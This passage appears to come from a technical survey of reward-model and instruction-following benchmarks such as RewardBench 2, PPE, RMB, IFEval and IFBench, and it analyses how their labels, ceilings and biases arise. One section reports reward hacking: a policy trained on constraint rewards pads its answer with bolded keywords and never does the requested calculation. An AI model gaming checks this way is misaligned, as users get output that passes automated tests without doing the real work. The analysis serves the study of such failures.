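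### Where judgement enters the labels

Malik and colleagues present RewardBench 2 as a test of accuracy rather than of preference. How far this is true depends on the subset.

For Factuality, GPT-4o first labeled responses as accurate or inaccurate, and the team built each item from one accurate and three inaccurate responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The team discarded the items where its choice differed from GPT-4o's label, which were about 30% of the total.

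Agreement between two judges is good evidence that a label is correct only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. As a rough model, suppose each judge is wrong on 17% of items, independently of the other, and a wrong judge is equally likely to choose any of the three other responses. They would agree about 70% of the time, as they did here, and only 1.4% of the surviving labels would be wrong. But if the judges share a false belief that affects 5% of all items, those items all pass the check and make up about 7% of the surviving labels. Spot checks by people can distinguish these cases where the agreement rate can't, although people may miss errors about the obscure facts on which language models are most likely to make the same mistake.

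Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped to choose the Factuality items, and only items on which it agreed with the label were kept. Yet it later scored only 73.3% on that subset as a judge. Different test prompts may partly explain this, since a judge asked for the best response rather than the most accurate one may also weigh clarity or completeness. But if its verdicts on accuracy are unstable, some labels depend on verdicts it would not repeat. Discarding the items on which it disagreed with the label probably also removed many of the hardest ones.

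The Factuality subset also includes made-to-order errors. Some of its rejected responses contain natural mistakes, while others come from models told to make subtle factual errors. Malik and colleagues found that items with only natural errors were the hardest for reward models. They kept both kinds (213 natural and 269 induced) because natural errors alone would have yielded too few items. This supports Frick and colleagues' objection as it applies to the level of the scores, since a reward model that scores 80% on the mixture would probably do worse on the mistakes a policy makes without being told to. The ranking of reward models is more reliable, because scores on the different versions of the subset had correlations above 0.85.

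Focus relies entirely on induced errors. A language model slightly rewrote each user's question, and the rejected responses answer the rewritten version. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the three rejected responses discuss its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. The label in this example is hard to dispute, but the team checked the method rather than every item, so some rewritten questions may have produced acceptable answers to the original question.

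Of the 21 leading models, 17 score above 90% on Focus. Focus is also the subset where reward models trained on the Skywork pairs had their largest lead over those trained on the Tulu pairs. Malik and colleagues say the Skywork collection produces very high scores on existing benchmarks. The collection may contain rejected responses made in a similar way to those in Focus, in which case part of a high Focus score comes from training on similar responses.

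In mathematics, the lack of an answer key was a bigger problem. The team sampled five answers from each of several models, took the most common final answer as correct, and used a small Llama model to decide which responses matched it. A majority of models can make the same mistake, and the small model sometimes misjudged answers with different units or rounding, so Malik and colleagues checked all 183 items by hand. The errors in the remaining rejected responses are natural ones. In one item, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and a rejected response calls it obtuse, claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. Manual checking makes Math more trustworthy than Factuality, but it takes a lot of work, which helps to explain why the subset is small.

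Safety labels depend on a policy about what a model should refuse. CoCoNot, the collection behind this subset, sorts requests that a model should not simply fulfil into categories. GPT-4o judged each response against written rules for its category, and people then verified every item. The team left out four kinds of request where opinion is divided or changing, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human.

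These precautions make the labels consistent with the policy, but the policy is still a judgment that people can dispute. In one item, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response refuses because of the risk of infection and scarring, and the three rejected ones give instructions. Plenty of people would prefer a guide with good advice on sterilisation, and a company that agreed with them would consider the benchmark's label wrong.

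The chosen response in every Safety item is a refusal, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%, and the subset can't detect one that favors refusals too much. The original RewardBench is more useful for that purpose because it has 250 harmless requests where the chosen response answers the question. RM-Bench has another 157 such requests.

In *VERA*, adapting an eight-billion-parameter judge to public preference data improved its scores on five of the benchmark's six subsets but lowered its accuracy on the sixth, Safety, from 81.4% to 50.4%. Safety accuracy may have fallen because the judge became worse at recognising harmful responses, or because it learned that people who compare chatbots usually prefer an answer to a refusal.

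## Benchmarks of human preference

Qualities such as tact and clarity have no answer key, so some benchmarks use people's choices as the labels. A reward model's accuracy on such a benchmark is the rate at which it agrees with the people who made those choices, on the prompts they judged and under the instructions they were given. A visitor trying out chatbots, a paid annotator filling in a five-point scale and a student with a list of criteria may choose differently between the same two responses without any of them making a mistake.

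### Votes from Chatbot Arena

The preference half of PPE comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, gets responses from two unnamed chat models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons, spread evenly over 20 leading chat models. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that a moderation filter flagged as harmful, then sampled 16,038 pairs from the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people, and about 55% of the prompts are in English. Because the filter took out harmful requests, the set barely tests how a reward model handles refusals.

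Frick and colleagues leave ties out when they calculate accuracy. The table gives results for some of the 2024 models they tested. The rank correlation compares two orderings of the 20 chat models, one based on the reward model's choices and the other on the votes. It is 1 if the orderings are identical. The last column is for the separate correctness pairs.

| Model | Agreement with votes (%) | Agreement when the shorter response won (%) | Rank correlation | Correctness pairs (%) |
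|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 67.3 | 52.3 | 0.97 | 68 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 0.93 | 69 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 45.8 | 0.76 | 60 |
| Length baseline | 59.8 | 6.1 | 0.34 | 46 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 62.7 | 0.86 | 61 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 54.0 | 0.69 | 64 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 54.5 | 0.95 | 56 |

An ensemble of LLM judges had the highest agreement with the Arena votes, 68.6%. Athene-RM-70B did best among the reward models. Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on Athene, so its training may have matched Arena voters' preferences more closely than other models' training did. Five of the 13 trained reward models agreed with the votes less often than the length baseline, which apparently picks the longer response, but three of those five were within a percentage point of it.

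The Skywork model in the last row agreed with barely more than half of the votes but still ranked the 20 chat models in almost the same order as the voters did. Each chat model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so a reward model's mistakes mostly cancel out if they don't favour any particular chat model. The length baseline's mistakes don't cancel out, because they always favour chat models that write long responses.

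### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and the label is one person's vote. A reward model that picks A has a 70% chance of matching the label, and one that picks B has a 30% chance, so no reward model can have an expected accuracy above 70% on that item. For a whole test, the highest possible expected accuracy is the average, across items, of the share of people in the majority. If the majority were 90% on half the items and 60% on the other half, a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would score 75% on average.

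Collecting more votes per item raises the ceiling. For the item on which 70% of people prefer A, the majority of three votes would be for A 78% of the time, and the majority of five votes 84% of the time. People would disagree just as much, but the label would match the minority's preference less often.

Researchers often don't know the majority shares, but they may report how often two annotators agree. If a share m of people prefers the more popular response, two people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If m were the same on every item, an agreement rate of 70% would mean a majority share, and therefore a ceiling, of about 82%. But two people would also agree 70% of the time if 60% of the items were toss-ups and everyone agreed on the other 40%, and then the ceiling would be 70%. These are the two extreme cases, so an agreement rate of 70% puts the ceiling for single-vote labels between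 70% and 82%.

PPE has one vote per pair, so nobody can calculate its ceiling this way. The ceiling can't be much below the best score, though, and the best scores differ by subject. The ensemble of judges matched 73.6% of the votes on mathematics prompts, 5 percentage points above its overall score, which suggests that voters are more consistent when they can check an answer.

A low ceiling also narrows the range of scores. If PPE's ceiling were 75%, the length baseline would have covered about 40% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, and the ensemble about three quarters. The 9-point gap between them would be more than a third of that distance.

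### RMB and labels made by a model

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of request and uses an LLM judge instead of voters to label the responses. Most of the prompts come from WildChat. The team sorted the prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness, and had 14 language models write responses. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo first listed up to five features that a good response should have, then scored every response from 1 to 5 by how many of those features it had. Two responses with different scores make a preference pair, unless the gap is 2.5 points or more, which the team considered too easy. The benchmark has 17,131 pairs on 3,155 prompts according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives slightly higher totals. It also has 3,786 lists in which a reward model must score one winner above at least two losers.

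The harmlessness labels are finer-grained than those in the safety parts of the RewardBench tests, where one response usually refuses and the other complies. If two responses are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance ranks higher. For example, a refusal of a privacy question ranks higher if it explains what the user could properly do instead.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 73.8%, and Starling-RM-34B was the best conventional reward model, with 71.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness pairs with 83.8%. Models did worst on privacy and intellectual property. In the sexual scenarios, some models scored above 70% and others scored below chance.

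Zhou and colleagues also conclude that a reward model can hardly judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well, because the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57 among the top ten models. This is weak evidence because they picked the ten by combined score. A model that is mediocre on one of the two gets into such a group only if it is strong on the other, and this selection produces a negative correlation by itself. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, the two pairwise scores have a correlation of about 0.7.

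To check the labels, three students compared the responses in a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the students' choices on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, while the students agreed with each other 70% and 86% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for a student as another student when judging helpfulness. It was a worse substitute when judging harmlessness, though the sample is small.

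The ceiling from the last section doesn't apply to these labels, because a reward model that reproduced GPT-4's scoring exactly would get 100%. Claude matched the helpfulness labels 83.8% of the time, more often than people did. Claude may have noticed flaws that the students missed, or it may share some of GPT-4's habits of judgement, which would explain part of its score. Gehrmann found a similar pattern when he asked two reasoning models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but none of the language models he tested matched the human labels more than 74% of the time.

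### Why annotators disagree

Reward model developers often collect several judgements per pair, keep the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on two datasets that kept every annotator's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, the annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

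The team then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
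| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other only prints a command prompt. Neither choice is clearly an annotation error. In the last row, however, some annotators probably missed a mistake or didn't think it mattered much.

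A reward model could in principle represent this kind of disagreement in the size of its score differences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the right difference is 0.85 for a pair that splits people 70 to 30, and 2.94 for a 95 to 5 split. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual training doesn't produce this pattern. When they compared strongly divisive pairs with the others, their Bradley-Terry model gave the divisive pair the smaller score difference only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's didn't help. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response did better, at 62%. It was no more accurate at picking the preferred response, so an ordinary leaderboard would show no difference between the two models.

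On MultiPref, the LLM judge named a winner about as often for divisive pairs (74%) as for pairs on which people agreed (73%). Where annotators were split between a response that complied and one that refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability, so that a chat model doesn't lose points for a policy that many people would endorse. This is sensible for a leaderboard with one winner per item. But a company whose users send such prompts every day still needs to know how its reward model ranks the responses, and should keep the prompts in a separate test.

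### Separating length and formatting from quality

In the Arena votes, the longer response usually wins. The PPE table shows how much some reward models depend on length. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with 62% of the votes overall but only 46% when the shorter response won. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward fell just below the length baseline overall but had the highest agreement of any model when the shorter response won. Which of the two models is better depends on whether people liked the responses partly for their extra length or were merely impressed by it.

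Two corrections from 2024 are meant to remove the effect of style from rankings of chat models. The first is for AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a chat model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the chat model, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the prompt. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. For example, if a chat model wins 60% of its comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that to its longer responses, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

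Style control in the Arena rankings works in much the same way but uses people's votes. The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model that gives each chat model a strength. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, so the strengths estimate how the models would compare if their responses had the same style. Neither correction covers tone, such as flattery or a confident manner, which is harder to count.

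Both also assume that the regression can separate style from substance. If the better chat models write longer responses because they include more useful material, the regression will attribute some of the effect of that material to length, and the correction will remove it. The disagreement over the necklace question also suggests that length is sometimes a real preference. A corrected score describes the preferences people would have had if length didn't matter to them. This is useful for finding reward models that score well by favoring length, but it no longer records what people chose.

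For reward models, it is simpler to build pairs in which style doesn't reveal the better response, as RM-Bench does, or to report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is preferred and pairs where the shorter one is. The second method needs no regression and works with any set of labelled pairs.

### Preferences that depend on the user

If 30% of people prefer the short necklace answer, a reward model that could identify those people could beat the 70% ceiling. *Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 items about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each item includes a user's question, the same user's earlier questions, and a list of points the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses, following instructions to cover the listed points in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one.

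Human annotators rated the chosen responses above 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 5 for meeting the user's points, and the rejected ones below 1.5. The paper claims that the two differ only in this respect, which slightly overstates the case because the rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could use these differences to help identify the chosen response without taking the individual user into account.

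The best model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, scored between 72% and 76% in the three domains, and most of the others scored between 60% and 75%. The paper takes this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization. In the main comparison, however, the models didn't see the user's record, because ordinary reward models can't use one and do worse when it is added to the prompt. Any score above 50% must therefore come from other clues, and the paper points to the overlap between personal preferences and general ones. The main results measure how well general preferences predict individual ones more than they measure any model's ability to adapt. Reward models built for personalization did no better, at 49% to 68%, although some of them normally learn from several questions per user and had only one here.

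### Choosing between preference and correctness labels

The argument for preference labels is that they reflect everything the user cared about. A correctness test would give full marks to a cold condolence letter if the name and date were right. Arena votes are also based on responses that chat models wrote without being told to make mistakes, and researchers can collect new votes whenever chat models or tastes change.

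However, votes make one group's taste the target. RLHF then applies that taste to everyone, including users who would have voted the other way, and the accuracy figure doesn't show who was in the group. People also can't vote against an error they don't notice. Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference don't necessarily align. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, for example, came second among the reward models on PPE's correctness pairs but scored below the length baseline on the votes.

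For code, mathematics and factual questions, correctness labels should usually determine which answer counts as better, because a user who prefers a wrong answer would normally change their mind on learning that it was wrong. The same applies to medical and legal questions, where preference labels can help choose among the accurate answers. For open-ended chat, writing help and emotional support, preference labels are the better test, provided the voters resemble the people who will use the product. A company with its own users would probably learn more from collecting several votes on each of a few hundred of their prompts than from raising a reward model's agreement with Arena voters by another point. The repeated votes would also let the company estimate the highest agreement a reward model could reach.

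Some of the disagreement comes from details missing from the prompt. The user who asked about necklaces didn't say how long the answer should be. If the user had set a limit of 60 words, the 356-word response would have broken it, and a word count would have settled the disagreement.

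## Benchmarks of instruction following

Researchers use "instruction following" to mean obeying a constraint such as a word limit, answering the question the user asked, or satisfying an open request with several requirements, such as a polite reply to an angry customer that offers a refund without admitting fault. A response can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A word limit is one of the easiest instructions to test, because a program can count the words.

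Suppose a user asks, "What causes the tides? Answer without the letter u." The table shows three possible responses, each marked in three ways. The last column uses a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Here the criteria are that the response names the Moon's gravity, explains how it moves the water, and avoids the letter u.

| Response | Avoids the letter u | Answers the question | Rubric criteria met |
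|---|---|---|---:|
| A. "Mainly the Moon. Its gravity is stronger on the near side of Earth than on the far side, which stretches the oceans." | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| B. "Mainly the Moon's gravity, which is stronger on the near side of Earth and stretches the oceans. The Sun adds a smaller effect." | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| C. "The sea gets tired and needs a rest." | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |

Every method passes A. A program that searches for the letter u also passes C, which is nonsense, and fails B because it contains the word "Sun". The rubric ranks B above C. Most users would probably also prefer B, unless they needed the answer for something like a word game.

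### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, which tests chat models on about 500 prompts. The prompts contain constraints from 25 templates, such as a minimum number of words or a list of keywords to include, and a short Python function checks each constraint.

IFEval produces four accuracy figures. Prompt-level accuracy counts a response as correct only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. A response that meets two constraints out of three scores zero on the first measure and two thirds on the second. Each measure has a strict and a loose version. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correctly formatted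 JSON, a data format that programs read. The response fails the strict check but passes the loose one, which tolerates an extra opening line. The strict figure is more useful if another program will read the output, since the extra line could make that program crash.

None of these checks measures the quality of the answer. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred language models, partly fixes this in its own IFEval-style test. A response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language scores zero, however many constraints it meets. Response C would still pass, because it is short, fluent and in English.

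### Good-looking answers to the wrong question

LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), uses 419 pairs of responses to test how well LLM judges can tell whether a response does what the user asked. One method for building the adversarial pairs takes an instruction and finds a closely related but different one. For the tides question, this might be "How do the tides affect fishing?" A weaker language model answers the original question and a stronger one answers the related question, so the response to the wrong question tends to be more impressive.

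Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat and Falcon did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, which suggests that polished writing misled them. GPT-4 did best but was well behind expert annotators, although better prompting improved its result by 10%. The Focus subset of RewardBench 2 uses a similar method.

A preference label shows only which response is better. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) criticises LLMBar because the preferred response may itself break an instruction. In the tides example, B is better than C but still contains a forbidden letter. The paper's own benchmark, VIFBench, has 820 single outputs, each labelled for whether it satisfies its instruction.

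### Rubrics for everything else

A short program cannot check whether a response follows an instruction such as "write a polite reply to this customer." Rubric-based tests split such a request into criteria and use an LLM judge to decide, yes or no, whether the response meets each one. The score is usually the share of criteria met, so it depends on how often the judge is right about a single criterion.

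*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,486 judgements. Four language models first judged every criterion, and the team discarded those on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the disputed criteria again, one at a time. Cases where they now agreed became the Easy set. Two strong reasoning models judged the rest, and the cases where both agreed became the Hard set.

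GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the Easy set but only 56.0% on the Hard set, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the Hard set, with 84.8%, but it had an advantage because it was one of the two models that set the Hard labels.

These figures make rubric judging look less reliable than it usually is, because the benchmark leaves out undisputed criteria. When Pan and colleagues compared the four judges with human annotators on a separate sample, the judges' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. The benchmark's labels matched people's verdicts on only 85% of a sample of 160, so a judge that always agreed with people would score about 85%. Judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time rather than the whole list, and when they explained their reasoning.

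### IFBench and the templates of IFEval

By 2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had learned IFEval's 25 templates rather than how to follow instructions in general. This was plausible because developers were openly training on similar material. To train Nemotron-4 340B, for example, Nvidia combined synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's categories.

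The team therefore wrote 58 new constraints, some based on what users said they had tried with language models and others meant to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires each sentence to be longer than the last by a fixed number of words. They added these constraints to unreleased WildChat prompts, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt. The resulting benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and uses the same kind of automatic checks as IFEval.

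GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Tulu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The drop alone can't establish this, because they chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably score lower on those than on IFEval constraints such as a minimum word count.

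Comparing several models on both tests helps, because IFBench is equally difficult for all of them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models that score within two points of each other on IFEval (83.4%, 83.5% and 85.4%) but score 29.4%, 50.8% and 35.9% respectively on IFBench. IFEval may hide real differences in skill because all three models are fairly near the top of its scale, or the models may have had different amounts of practice on its templates. Either way, a score in the mid-80s on IFEval is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar constraints.

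### Training on more kinds of constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models to follow constraints. They wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with those from IFEval. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt and received a reward for the constraints it met. Programs checked the responses, replacing the reward model used in RLHF.

The experiments test several kinds of generalisation separately. In one, the team kept the templates but changed the numbers, for instance by training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. Scores were lower than when the two ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

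In another experiment, they trained on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5 to 25 IFEval templates. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval templates. This is better evidence than the original drop that training on IFEval's templates mainly improves performance on those templates. Putting several constraints in each training prompt improved both scores. Up to five or six per prompt worked best, even though IFEval uses at most three and IFBench at most two.

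The table shows the main results, along with win rates for general chat answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and training | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu 3 8B, before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same model, after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same model, with a reward model added to the training | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained from the base model | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

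Tulu's score on IFBench rose by 19 points, so a good deal of the training transferred. When the same starting model was trained on different prompts in a separate experiment, it scored 89.7% on IFEval but only 30.6% on IFBench. The two trained models would look nearly equal if judged by IFEval alone.

However, the gain of 19 points somewhat overstates the transfer to new constraints. The published lists of training and test constraints share an entry, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe them as separate. It requires a given keyword to appear at a specific position in a specific sentence. Other constraints are closely similar. IFTrain requires a palindrome and IFBench requires at least ten, and both require the model to copy a span of the prompt, with positions counted in characters in one and words in the other. A stricter test would measure the gain only on constraints that don't closely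 resemble any in training.

### Meeting the constraint at the answer's expense

This training lowered Tulu's win rate on general answers by 12 points, as the last column of the table shows. Qwen met more of IFBench's constraints than Tulu did but won almost none of its AlpacaEval comparisons, partly because it had never had ordinary chat training. When GPT-4.1 rated responses to the benchmark prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher scores to the policy from before constraint training.

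In one example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires the answer to have at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model had learned to produce its own version of response C, and printed the keywords in bold over and over without attempting the calculation.

To reduce the problem, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A response that met a constraint earned a bonus of 1 if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but left only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench.

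A leaderboard that reports only constraint accuracy would miss this problem. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and several developers of leading models use only the constraint score from IFBench. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, propose a test that also scores the main task. The model drafts a document from a topic and an outline, and each constraint applies to particular sections. Programs check some constraints and judges check the rest. Goldstein and colleagues also report that training on their material leads to much less of this behaviour than training on IFTrain.

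### Precise Instruction Following in RewardBench 2

The constraint tests described so far evaluate policies. RewardBench 2 tests reward models with its Precise Instruction Following subset, in which one response to each prompt meets a constraint and three don't. In one item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The responses all explain the Greek word in much the same way, but one of the rejected responses puts three emojis together at the end of its text.

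Malik and colleagues took all four responses to each prompt from the same language model, so that the responses would be about equally good apart from whether they met the constraint. They removed the constraints that harmed answers the most, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They also checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't made the chosen response worse, so response C could not have been a chosen response here.

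This makes the labels fair, but the subset can't measure how a reward model weighs a broken constraint against a bad answer. A program that only searched for the letter u would get the tides item right. A reward model could do well on the subset and still score C above B.

It is nevertheless the hardest of the six subsets for most models, by a wider margin than sampling error on 160 items could explain. A larger model doesn't seem to help much. When Malik and colleagues trained two Llama reward models on the same preference data, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4%. One likely reason for the low scores is that the four responses are so similar in general quality that a reward model can only pick the right one by detecting a specific violation, such as a missing emoji.

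Weng and colleagues had a language model read each prompt and write code to check whether responses met its constraints. They then averaged the result with a rubric score and an overall quality score. This raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on the subset from 34.4% to 53.8%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's from 61.8% to 71.0%.

Even 71% is lower than one might expect from a method that includes code. If a prompt has one checkable constraint and the code is correct, breaking the constraint lowers a response's score by a third of the maximum. A response of similar quality could rarely make up that loss in the rest of its score. The code was therefore probably missing or wrong in many of the remaining errors.

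The subset and IFBench share their categories of constraint, so a developer could use IFBench's public checking programs to make thousands of preference pairs about emojis and sentence lengths, train a reward model on them, and raise its score without using any prompts from RewardBench 2. Removing overlapping prompts from the training data would not prevent this. The higher score would show how well the reward model recognises constraints it was trained on, which is useful to a company whose users ask for those constraints, but not whether it can check new ones. Developers should therefore state which constraint templates their training data contained, and ideally report accuracy on the others separately.

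### Ranking responses with several requirements

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) is a broader test for reward models and LLM judges. Its 842 instructions have an average of 5.4 constraints each, including constraints on style and situation that no program can check. Some instructions come from earlier turns of a conversation or from a system prompt, which contains the standing directions a company gives its chat model.

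For each instruction, one language model wrote eight responses. Programs checked the constraints where they could, and students checked the rest. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If one response has the right length but the wrong tone, and the other has the reverse, the benchmark doesn't rank them. Annotators then removed pairs in which the responses differed noticeably in other ways, such as writing quality.

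The results use Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if a judge puts every pair in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is halfway between the correlation and 1, so a correlation of 0.5 means the judge ordered 75% of pairs correctly. The table gives results for models that scored or compared whole responses without a list of the constraints.

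| Model | Single turn | Conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, as a judge | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-32B, as a judge | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
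| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as a judge | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 | 0.054 |

The Skywork model did best among the reward models, but its average of 0.133 means it put only about 57% of pairs in the right order. It scored 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, which would require it to win about 87% of single comparisons if they were independent. Evidently, a reward model that can spot one broken constraint in a short request may still fail to keep track of five.

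Wen and colleagues take the results as a sign that dedicated reward models generalise poorly. The strongest judges are far ahead of the reward models, but some of the gap probably reflects how capable and recent those judges are, since the Skywork reward model, with eight billion parameters, did slightly better than Qwen3-32B and clearly better than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

General models judged responses better when they were given a list of the constraints and judged each one separately. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.288 to 0.395, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people doing the same task. Conventional reward models can't use the list this way because they give only one score for the whole response. Even with the list, the judges missed many violations, and they had the most trouble with constraints of style and situation.

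## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

A developer choosing a reward model mostly wants to know which one will lead to better responses, and accuracy on a test set is only indirect evidence of that. A benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores predict results in a particular use. It can be high for one use and low for another, so anyone who claims a benchmark predicts downstream performance should state what the reward models were used for, with which policy and on which tasks.

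In best-of-N sampling, the result is the quality of the responses the reward model picks. An accuracy test measures something close to this, because the reward model only has to rank responses that the policy already writes. Picking the best of 16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, while RLHF has no such limit. The result of RLHF is the quality of the policy after training, when it may write responses unlike any in the test set.

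### Picking the best of 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on prompts from seven public language model benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. An early version of Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Each reward model picked one, and the team scored it as Tulu's answer. The reward models' average scores on these tasks and on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

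If both sets of averages are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.87 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen reward models has about an 84% chance of also picking better responses than the other. For two models with nearly equal benchmark scores, the chance would be close to 50%.

The Math subset of RewardBench 2 predicted results in mathematics and coding well. The benchmark was a weaker predictor of results on IFEval and on PopQA, a test of factual recall, but those two tests also correlated less strongly with the other tasks. The Focus and Ties subsets were poorer predictors than the other subsets, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of any task that directly tests the same skills.

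The choice of policy also matters. The team tried stronger policies, including the finished Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that it made less difference which response a reward model picked. If 15 of the 16 responses are right, even a random choice will be right 94% of the time. A weaker policy allows a more informative comparison of reward models, but it also means that the 0.87 figure describes a setting in which the choice of response matters a lot.

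### Seventeen training runs

For RLHF, Malik and colleagues ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, with 17 reward models. Every run started from the same early Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows the range of results in each group. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 (%) | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
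|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
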